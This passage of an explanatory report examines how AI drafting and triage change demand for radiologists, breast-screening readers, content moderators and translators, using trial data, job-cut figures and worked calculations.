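How far drafts reduce the demand for radiologists depends on how much of their day radiologists spend reading and reporting. The 36 per cent figure comes from hospital staff in 2012. In a comment under Mousa's article, a reader objected that many radiologists now work remotely, with almost no patient contact and little contact with other doctors. Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded the reporting software company Rad AI, told Hardner that reporting took 75 to 80 per cent of a radiologist's day. Chang has a commercial reason to stress this, but he also used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which must have left little time for other work.

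The table shows how different time savings would affect each kind of radiologist, and how many years of 5 per cent annual growth in scans would make up for the lost hours.

| Cut in reading and reporting time | Total hours saved if this work is 36% of the day | Years of growth to offset it | Total hours saved if it is 75% of the day | Years of growth to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 1.1 | 11% | 2.4 |
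| 50% | 18% | 4.1 | 38% | 9.6 |
| 90% | 32% | 8.0 | 68% | 23 |

Growth of 5 per cent a year would offset a saving of 15 per cent (about what the Rotterdam and Northwestern X-ray studies found) within two or three years, even for remote radiologists. If drafts halved the time, as in the developers' test, demand would take several years to recover for hospital radiologists and almost a decade for remote ones. Some of the saving would go to covering vacancies before anybody lost a job. But 5 per cent may be too high for the country as a whole, and slower growth would lengthen all these periods.

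Employers would also have to decide whether to use the time saved to cut costs or to examine more patients. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) argues that, because hospitals could do either, existing evidence cannot settle how many radiologists there will be. Wachter suspects that medicine will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number to read far more scans, but expects the change to take several decades. Hospitals with long queues have more reason to examine more patients before cutting costs. Britain, for instance, has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs.

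## The second reader in breast cancer screening

A radiologist usually reads a scan alone, but many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists independently read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. If either suspects cancer, radiologists at the site typically discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. This practice, called double reading, is meant to catch cancers that one reader overlooks.

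Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading doubles the labour even though the vast majority of mammograms show no cancer. The Berlin software company Vara puts the share of normal mammograms at around 97 per cent. The second reader's review therefore mostly confirms that the first reader was right to find nothing.

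Researchers have considered replacing the second reader with software for over twenty years. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a British trial of whether less qualified readers using software could replace a radiologist as second reader. In 2008 a larger randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with software "could be an alternative to double reading". By then the same kind of software was common in the United States but was bringing little benefit there.

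### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection marks areas of an image that might show cancer and leaves the radiologist to judge them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) traces its spread. The Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammograms in 1998, but by 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5 per cent of screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software cost over $400 million a year. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so it gave them an extra check and did not replace a second reader.

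The first large study of the software's effects in ordinary practice covered 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. At the seven that adopted the software, the biopsy rate rose by 20 per cent, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of the software, 156 women had false recalls and 14 had unnecessary biopsies. These ratios are rough, since the increase in cancers found was small enough to be due to chance. The seven facilities read only about 31,000 mammograms with the software, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

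Lehman and colleagues had much more data, 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, and still found no benefit. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Among the 107 radiologists who used it for only some mammograms, sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 83.3 per cent with the software and 89.6 per cent without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the sensitivity result because it comes from a subgroup.

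The software also created work for radiologists. Under the most optimistic assumptions about its accuracy, it would help a radiologist find one more cancer in every 1,000 women, but the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

### Relying on missing prompts

Radiologists may do worse with such software because they treat the absence of a mark as a sign that the image is normal. Alberdi and colleagues tested what happens when the software fails by giving 20 British readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer. They chose the cases so that the software had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without the software's output.

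The researchers had told the readers to examine each film in the normal way before looking at the software's prompts. Even so, the readers with the software caught 52 per cent of the cancers, significantly fewer than the readers without it. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had missed.

Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the readers could have affected the result. But 12 of the 20 readers with software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so the group with software was better qualified and would be expected to find more cancers. A stronger reason for caution is that the software missed two-thirds of the cancers in this test, about twice the share it missed in the British trial. The experiment therefore exaggerates how often readers would face a missing prompt, though it still shows how they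 may respond to one.

Newer software is more accurate, but readers can still rely on it too much. Inside Precision Medicine reports a study by German and Dutch researchers in which incorrect suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately. In double reading, a second opinion is worth less if both readers defer to the same program.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

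Sweden's MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to display them, which radiologists were instructed to do at the end of the reading.

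| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. Second readings fell by much more, about 92 per cent, because every woman still had a first reading. Only the 7.2 per cent of examinations that scored 10 and the 0.7 per cent that the software failed to score were read twice.

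Radiologists with AI support detected 29 per cent more cancers, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 51 per cent, and raised almost the same number of false alarms. Their judgement still mattered. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 per cent of them.

The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with 16 radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. It compared one radiologist with AI to two radiologists without it, so it can't show how many more cancers a second radiologist would have found if both had used AI. Matching the old double reading took much less review with AI, but a second reader might still be useful if the goal is to find as many cancers as possible.

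### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

Detecting more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The main outcome of MASAI was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading.

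MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a limit the researchers set in advance. Researchers use this design when the new method has some other advantage, such as needing less labour. The limit in MASAI was 20 per cent more interval cancers, which would be about one additional case for every 2,800 women screened.

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed the test because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, though not by much. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12 per cent difference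 as a reduction due to AI.

Radiologists in the AI group detected 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance affects both numbers, but the gap suggests that most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Doctors would have found some at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have needed treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in detection of the lowest-grade early tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless.

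### The PRAIM study in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose whether to use Vara's software for it. The software tagged examinations as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It displayed an alert if a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an examination it had rated highly suspicious.

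After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6 per cent. The recall rate was about the same. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of about 8 per cent, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment.

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used Vara's software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This made cancers more common in the comparison group, which would hide part of any benefit from AI. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods, but a randomised trial like MASAI doesn't need such a correction.

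PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, but Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. This would have removed 56.7 per cent of the readings. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than with standard double reading, and the recall rate 15 per cent lower. Screening would have missed 45 cancers that radiologists found in examinations tagged as normal, or 1.6 per cent of all the cancers in the study.

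The saving in hours would have been smaller than the saving in readings, because radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. At these speeds, normal-tagged examinations made up 59 per cent of the AI group but only about 46 per cent of the reading time.

### Certification of a system that reports alone

In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for software that may report a screening examination as normal without a radiologist if it classifies the examination as clearly normal. Eisemann and colleagues had only simulated this. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining examinations. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes the certification as the first regulatory clearance for AI that closes a breast screening case without a radiologist.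 It covers only organised screening, so it does not apply to women who already have symptoms.

The company says the certification rested on a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily indicators of the software's performance, and each site's rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. Such monitoring can catch a sudden fault, but it would be slow to reveal a small loss of accuracy. A site that screens 10,000 women a year would find about 62 cancers at the average rate in PRAIM, and chance could easily change that number by 15. If the software began to miss one cancer in ten, the drop would be hard to notice at a single site within a year.

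Vara also presents ATMON as a form of the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require for such devices from August 2028. If regulators agree, people will have to supervise the system but not read each image, which would take far fewer hours than double reading.

The Next Web notes that PRAIM, the main published evidence behind the certification, tested AI as an aid to two radiologists. The simulation in PRAIM supports the new use, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. They might read them differently, since a much larger share would contain cancer.

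Programmes may use Vara's triage system wherever national guidelines allow it, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports. Vara named no programme that had adopted it and said none would do so "tomorrow". In Germany's screening programme, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each examination, so the guideline would probably have to change before the programme could adopt the system. Adoption could then be quick, because Vara's software already handles at least half of the country's screening.

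### How much more screening would keep the hours level

In the identity for hours of review, AI lowers the share of readings that go to people. A 44 per cent cut leaves 56 per cent of the readings, so if the time per reading stays the same, screening would have to rise by about 79 per cent (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.79) to keep total hours level. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates on the same assumption. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites the non-randomised study that produced the first estimate. The last comes from a retrospective Norwegian study, described by Yao and Chae, in which AI would have missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening.

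| Evidence | Cut in readings | Extra screening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-randomised study | 34% | 52% |
| MASAI | 44% | 79% |
| PRAIM simulation | 57% | 131% |
| Norwegian retrospective study | about 70% | about 230% |

Governments decide which women to invite for screening and how often, so cheaper reading does not automatically lead to more screening. But governments are widening the age range. Eisemann and colleagues note that recent guidelines also recommend screening for women aged 40 or 45 to 49 and 70 to 74. If the number of women and their attendance were the same at every age, extending a programme from ages 50–69 to 45–74 would add 50 per cent more screening, and extending it to 40–74 would add 75 per cent. The wider extension would almost make up for the cut in reading in MASAI, but it could happen only once. Sweden already invites women aged 40 to 74, so it would have to screen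 them more often instead.

### Shortages and posts

None of these studies reports that a programme has cut radiologists' posts, but they counted readings and cancers, not jobs. The researchers mostly present AI as a remedy for staff shortages. Hernström and colleagues say it would free breast radiologists for more complex work with patients, and AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) says it could reduce their workload without replacing them. These are proposals, and the trials did not track how hospitals used the time saved.

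The time saved is also modest. The average reading in PRAIM's AI group took about 50 seconds. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in MASAI come to about 670 hours, less than half of one full-time post for a year. If each reading took twice as long, the saving would still be less than one post. AI support also led to 83 more recalls, but these would cancel out the 670 hours saved only if each took a radiologist about eight hours.

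Most of the radiologists in MASAI read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. At 50 seconds each, 5,000 readings take about 70 hours, or two working weeks. Second reading is therefore a task radiologists fit in alongside other work rather than a separate occupation. Software could eliminate almost all of it with hardly any effect on the number of radiologists, and it would do little to relieve a general shortage of them.

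Programmes could instead use AI to find more cancers with the same number of readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that tested both options, one radiologist with AI as the other reader detected 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists with AI as a third reader also did better than standard double reading. Replacing one radiologist with AI removes half of the initial readings, while adding AI as a third reader removes none, so the demand for readers depends more on which option a programme chooses than on how accurate the software is.

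Britain is now testing the first option on a much larger scale. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites. Two people currently read each mammogram there, and software may replace the second.

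## Content moderators at Facebook and other platforms

Radiologists still look at almost every mammogram in breast screening, but employees of a large social media platform don't look at most posts, because users publish far more than any workforce could read. Content moderators, also called reviewers, decide whether particular posts break the platform's rules on subjects such as violence, hate speech and fraud. Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, more than tripled the number of its reviewers in 2017 and 2018, while its software was improving. More recently, Meta and the video platform TikTok have cut moderation jobs and let AI make more of the decisions.

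### How a platform moderates a post

When someone publishes a post, software estimates how likely the post is to break each rule. If a violation is extremely likely, the platform removes the post automatically. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company had handled spam this way for years and was extending the method to every type of violation. Suspicious but less clear-cut posts can go to human reviewers, as can posts that users report.

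*Hard Questions*, a 2018 post by Silver, Facebook's vice president of operations, describes how people review reported posts. The system sends each report to a team that knows the language or has training in the type of violation. Reviewers work through a queue of posts and pass difficult cases to specialists. Some decisions depend on context, because a racial slur can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. Facebook audits a sample of reviewers' decisions every week and also checks the auditors' work. Users can appeal a removal, and human reviewers have usually decided the appeals.

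A company partly determines the share of flagged posts that people review by choosing when software removes posts automatically. Suppose software flags 100,000 posts, and rates 30,000 of them at least 95 per cent likely to break a rule and another 30,000 between 80 and 95 per cent likely. If the company automatically removes posts rated 95 per cent or higher, people review the other 70,000. If it lowers the threshold to 80 per cent, they review 40,000. The software has not improved, and if its ratings are accurate, between 1,500 and 6,000 of the additional 30,000 removals are mistakes.

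### Zuckerberg's forecast

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before the US Senate in April 2018. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that nearly all the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed was flagged by its software before any person saw it. He said hate speech was harder because of its linguistic nuances, but he was optimistic that Facebook would have tools to deal with some of those nuances "over a five to 10 year period" (between 2023 and 2028).

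Zuckerberg forecast more accurate flagging but did not say when Facebook would need fewer reviewers. He told the senators that the company would have 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. The technology site Inverse quoted him as saying that until the work was more automated, there would be "a higher error rate than I'm happy with". The Washington Post, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, counted about 23 references to AI in five hours of testimony and complained that he could not say when or how AI would solve Facebook's problems.

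### Why the number of reviewers tripled

Facebook had 4,500 reviewers in May 2017, when Zuckerberg announced that it would hire 3,000 more. In a July 2018 post, Silver put the number at 7,500. Facebook updated the post that December to say that over 30,000 people worked on safety and security and that about half of them, roughly 15,000, were reviewers. These figures include contractors and the staff of partner companies.

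Growth in content can explain only part of the increase in reviewers. Facebook's monthly users rose by about 20 per cent between March 2017 and December 2018, from 1.94 billion to 2.32 billion. Even if each user had posted twice as much, the volume of content would have grown 2.4-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 3.3-fold.

Public pressure fits the timing of the hiring better. Zuckerberg announced the 3,000 new moderator jobs after users had broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook. Later in 2017, Congress questioned the company about Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, and Facebook promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000. A German law that took full effect in January 2018 added to the work by giving large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Facebook needed German speakers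 to comply, and Silver lists Germany among the countries with review sites.

Better software may also have created work for reviewers, as it can for auditors, by flagging suspicious posts that no user had reported. But Facebook could have left those posts unread, so the software alone did not force it to hire anyone. No published figures show how many of the 10,500 additional reviewers were hired for each reason, but the hiring promises came soon after scandals, which suggests that pressure mattered most.

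### Human decisions as training data

Reviewers' decisions can also serve as training data for automated moderation. Engineers can train a model on millions of posts, each paired with a reviewer's decision, to predict what a reviewer would decide, then test it on decisions they kept out of the training data. Facebook acknowledged in 2020 that its AI relied on a large amount of training data from its reviewers' work. The language models that Meta now uses for moderation learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

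The reviewers Facebook hired in 2017 and 2018 therefore helped build their own replacement. Bank tellers and telephone operators did not, because cash machines and dial telephones don't learn from workers' decisions. Radiologists' reports can also train AI, but they are scattered among many hospitals, whereas a platform holds all its reviewers' decisions.

Platforms still need people to make new decisions, because slang, scams and the rules change. But testing a model takes far fewer human decisions than doing its work by hand. To measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within half a percentage point, a company needs people to check about 7,300 randomly chosen decisions, whether the model makes a million decisions or a billion. If it did this for ten kinds of violation in each of 50 languages, people would check 3.65 million decisions. At a minute each, that is about 61,000 hours, or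 36 full-time posts for a year. Repeating this every month would take about 430 posts, around 3 per cent of the number of reviewers Facebook had in 2018 (15,000).

*The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university, reports that AI companies are increasingly replacing data annotators who do basic classification with specialists, and that advertisements for annotators with doctorates have become fairly common. In February 2026, Meta ended a large contract, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work.

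### Job cuts at TikTok and Meta's contractors

TikTok dismissed several hundred people in Malaysia in October 2024, many of them moderators, as it expanded automated moderation. Cuts in Europe and the United States followed. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) gives the figures for TikTok's European offices, and *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers the Nashville office. The largest single cut was at a company that moderated for Meta in Barcelona (*Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

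| Employer and place | Date | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| Telus, Barcelona (for Meta) | 2025 | 2,062 |
| TikTok, Netherlands | by August 2025 | 300 |
| TikTok, Germany | by August 2025 | 150 |
| TikTok, London | August 2025 | 300 |
| TikTok, Ireland | announced July 2026 | 667 |
| TikTok, Nashville | from October 2026 | 250 |

The Irish and Nashville figures may include people who were not moderators. The Irish figure also counts only job cuts. TikTok planned to create 320 new posts in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Israel says the 667 jobs were 40 per cent of TikTok's Irish workforce, so the net loss would be about 21 per cent.

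AI is only one possible reason for these cuts. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) notes that TikTok did not attribute the July 2026 round to AI moderation and said it was concentrating staff in "key operating hubs". Israel reports that the platforms are also moving some of the work to lower-cost countries, where the same jobs may reappear at lower wages. In Barcelona, Telus said its contract with Meta had ended. A minority union alleges in court that the dismissals were retaliation, since more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination.

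Meta had also relaxed its rules. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said its moderation involved "too many mistakes and too much censorship". He ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and removed some restrictions on discussing topics such as immigration and gender (Hendrix, 2025). Relaxing a platform's rules reduces the amount of content to review, even if its software stays the same.

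In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the vendors that have supplied moderators. Meta said it would introduce each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods, and that people would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

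By June, large language models had replaced half of all human review requests, according to heise, and Meta expected AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Financial Times' sources said Meta was replacing human reviewers with AI mainly to help pay for its investment in AI, which Meta denies. RMIT reported in July that 720 jobs were at risk at a Dublin contractor that moderates content and trains AI.

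Some coverage presented this forecast about tasks as one about jobs. Hutchinson (2026) is headlined *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but the reported figure covers tasks, and only for some types of content. If reviewers spent half their hours on those types, a 90 per cent cut in those hours would remove 45 per cent of their total hours.

Meta may also miss its target. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a Reuters investigation into a separate plan to have AI agents do much of the work of Meta's own employees. Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of that plan when the technology fell short.

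### How much more content would keep the hours level

If the time per item stays the same, halving the share of content sent to human reviewers reduces their total hours unless the volume of content at least doubles. After a 90 per cent cut, the volume would have to grow tenfold to keep hours level. At 20 per cent growth a year, volume would take almost four years to double and almost 13 to grow tenfold, whereas Meta planned to raise the automated share from half to nine-tenths, for some content, within months.

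AI-generated posts add to the volume of content, but probably not enough to make up for a halving of human reviewers' share of the work. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites an estimate that AI generates around 16 per cent of the internet and perhaps 40 per cent of the business network LinkedIn. If people would have posted none of this without AI, it has increased the amount of content by 19 per cent overall and 67 per cent on LinkedIn. The amount would have to double to offset the halving, unless AI-generated posts break the rules more often than others.

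But reviewers' hours can fall much more slowly than the number of items they review. Silver notes that a reviewer can usually identify nudity within seconds, while impersonation may take much longer to confirm. Suppose a queue holds 900 easy posts that take ten seconds each and 100 hard ones that take three minutes each. The easy posts take 2.5 hours and the hard ones 5. Software that handles every easy post removes 90 per cent of the items but only a third of the hours. If content then grew by 50 per cent, reviewers would work as many hours as before. But Meta wants AI to take over some of the hard work too, in areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

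Percentages can also make the remaining work look smaller than it is. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, Elton (2026) reported in November that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them with automated detection. The other 3 per cent could be as many as 5.6 million videos. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 94,000 hours, the work of about 200 full-time moderators for the quarter. Moderators also have to watch the videos they decide to leave up.

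Lower costs do little to restore moderators' jobs by raising demand, because users do not buy moderation. The platform decides how much to provide, under pressure from advertisers, governments and the public. It may well check more content if checking becomes cheaper, but AI can do the additional checks. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while it previously covered around 80 languages. Hiring people to moderate in all those languages would have created many jobs.

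### Whether the software is as good as the reviewers

Meta's internal tests indicated that the language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more violations. The reduction in errors is modest. If people are wrong about 10 posts in 100, the models would be wrong about 8.7. These figures are averages, so the results could be worse for a particular language or rule.

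Meta has published larger gains for individual problems. Its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes such results as early-stage test results. Meta chose which results to publish, and it has an interest in showing that cheaper moderation is also better. The results make it plausible that AI outperforms reviewers at some tasks, but they are weaker support for replacing reviewers at every task.

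Evidence from other sources is less flattering but also less systematic. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cite what they call a "jarring" error statistic for Meta's terrorism-detection software from documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. Another leaked document included an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. The share of removals made by software is therefore a poor measure of quality, because a platform can find 97 per cent of its removals automatically and still miss most of what breaks its rules.

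Those documents concern older software. Heise reports that some Meta employees think the company is introducing the language models too quickly and without adequate measures of performance, and that the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism. Interpreting context is a persistent problem, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, CyberWell's October 2026 submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers some of the worst material, though they also see risks.

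None of this evidence gives an independent error rate for the models. To measure one, outside reviewers would have to judge a random sample of posts without knowing what the AI or Meta's staff had decided. The sample would have to include posts the platform left up, or it would miss violations that nobody caught.

### Objections from moderators and regulators

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from material that automated systems miss, including terrorist content and child abuse. A former Meta trainer made a similar argument in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026). Both know the work well, although moderators also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

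In an open letter that Israel quotes, the Irish technology workers' union objected that the threatened jobs at TikTok included those of specialists who write the rules, experts on local languages, and people who deal with child abuse and violent extremism. Companies usually say that human experts will keep this kind of work when AI takes over the routine decisions.

Losing these jobs also has benefits, because the work can do serious harm. RMIT mentions 140 former moderators diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Reviewers who handle only what software cannot decide may see less graphic material, or may spend the whole day on the most disturbing cases.

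Regulators have more power than moderators to keep people involved. The European Union's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding users' complaints about moderation solely by automated means. It sets no minimum number of reviewers, so a platform could comply with a small appeals team that uses AI. Israel reports that in July 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect minors adequately, which could lead to a large fine. A fine would give TikTok a reason to improve its moderation, but the company could try to do so with software.

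Unpaid moderators already do some of the checking on platforms. Gilbert, who helps run a history forum on Reddit, describes how ChatGPT gave its volunteers the extra job of keeping out AI-generated answers. The need for review there has grown, but no paid jobs have been added.

### Was the forecast wrong?

Facebook doubled its number of reviewers within months of Zuckerberg's testimony, so anyone who took it as a sign that they would soon lose their jobs was wrong about the next few years. He had instead forecast that automated tools would become able to handle linguistic nuance sometime between 2023 and April 2028. In 2023, language models had only just become widely available. By June 2026, a little over eight years after the hearing, Meta was using them for half of the decisions it would previously have sent to people. If Meta's test results are even roughly right, the tools now handle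 nuance well enough to meet his fairly modest description, and his timing was good.

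## Translators and medical transcriptionists who correct machine drafts

Translators and medical transcriptionists became reviewers only when machines began to write first drafts, whereas content moderators were reviewers from the start. Translators used to write the whole text in the second language, and transcriptionists used to type up what doctors dictated. Many in both occupations now correct a machine's draft instead, which translators call post-editing. The number of medical transcriptionists in the United States has fallen by more than half since 1999, but the country had more interpreters and translators in 2025 than in 2016.

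### How post-editing works

Most freelance translators get at least some of their work from agencies. For post-editing, the agency runs the text through translation software. The translator then compares each sentence of the draft with the original and accepts, changes or rewrites it. In light post-editing, the translator fixes only mistakes that change the meaning or make the text hard to follow. In full post-editing, the translator also corrects terminology, tone and style so that the result reads as well as a human translation. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) described machine translation with human post-editing as already the industry's standard method.

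Agencies pay for this work in three ways. When they pay per word, usually at a discount from the translation rate, a translator who gets a bad draft does more work for the same money. When they pay per hour, they cover the extra time. They can also pay by edit distance, a count of the words the translator inserted, deleted or replaced. A translator who changes 150 words in a draft of 1,000 has an edit distance of about 15 per cent and earns more than one who changes 50. But much of the work is reading sentences that turn out to be correct, which edit distance does not measure.

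For *Lost in compensation* (2025), Girletti and Lefer surveyed 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. Most in both countries thought hourly pay suited post-editing best, but Belgian agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 cases respondents described. In 81 per cent of cases paid by the word, the agencies also applied discounts based on translation software. These discounts typically lower the rate for sentences that resemble earlier translations.

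### What happens to hourly pay and total hours

A translator who translates 500 words an hour at €0.10 a word earns €50 an hour. If correcting a machine draft takes 40 per cent as long as translating from scratch, the same translator could correct 1,250 words an hour. At half the rate per word, they would earn €62.50 an hour, or 25 per cent more.

A 10,000-word order that used to provide 20 hours of work and €1,000 now provides 8 hours and €500. Translation volume would have to grow 2.5-fold to restore the hours and double to restore the income. If clients' prices also halved, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.3 to keep total hours the same.

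The result depends heavily on how long correcting takes. The table assumes that the rate per word halves in every case.

| Time to correct, compared with translating | Change in hourly pay | Growth in volume needed to keep hours level |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +25% | 150% |
| 50% | none | 100% |
| 70% | −29% | 43% |
| 100% | −50% | none |

Translators often say that correcting saves less time than agencies assume. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, says thorough checking is two or three times harder than translating because it means comparing the draft with the original. A subtitle translator told the newspaper that one big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. To earn the same hourly pay at the lower rate, a translator would have to correct subtitles in no more than 30 per cent of the time it takes to translate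 them.

In Girletti and Lefer's data, Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. Their average hourly rates were much closer, at €35.40 and €33.04. Dividing the hourly rates by the word rates gives speeds of about 350 words an hour for translation and 550 for post-editing, so post-editing a text would take roughly 64 per cent as long as translating it. These estimates are rough because the hourly averages come from five translators and seven post-editors.

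### Forecasts and employment since 2016

Neural machine translation, which uses neural networks trained on many translated sentences, came into wide use in 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still projected that the number of interpreters and translators would rise by 18 per cent between 2016 and 2026, according to the trade news site Slator. The bureau had projected a 22 per cent rise for 2008 to 2018, citing international ties and a growing number of US residents who did not speak English (Media dis-n-dat's *Interpreter jobs expected to be employment growth area* (2010)).

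| Year | Interpreters and translators | Their median pay | Median pay, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 | $37,040 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | – | – |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 | $50,980 |
| 2026 (projected in 2017) | 80,300 | – | – |
| 2035 (current projection) | 75,400 | – | – |

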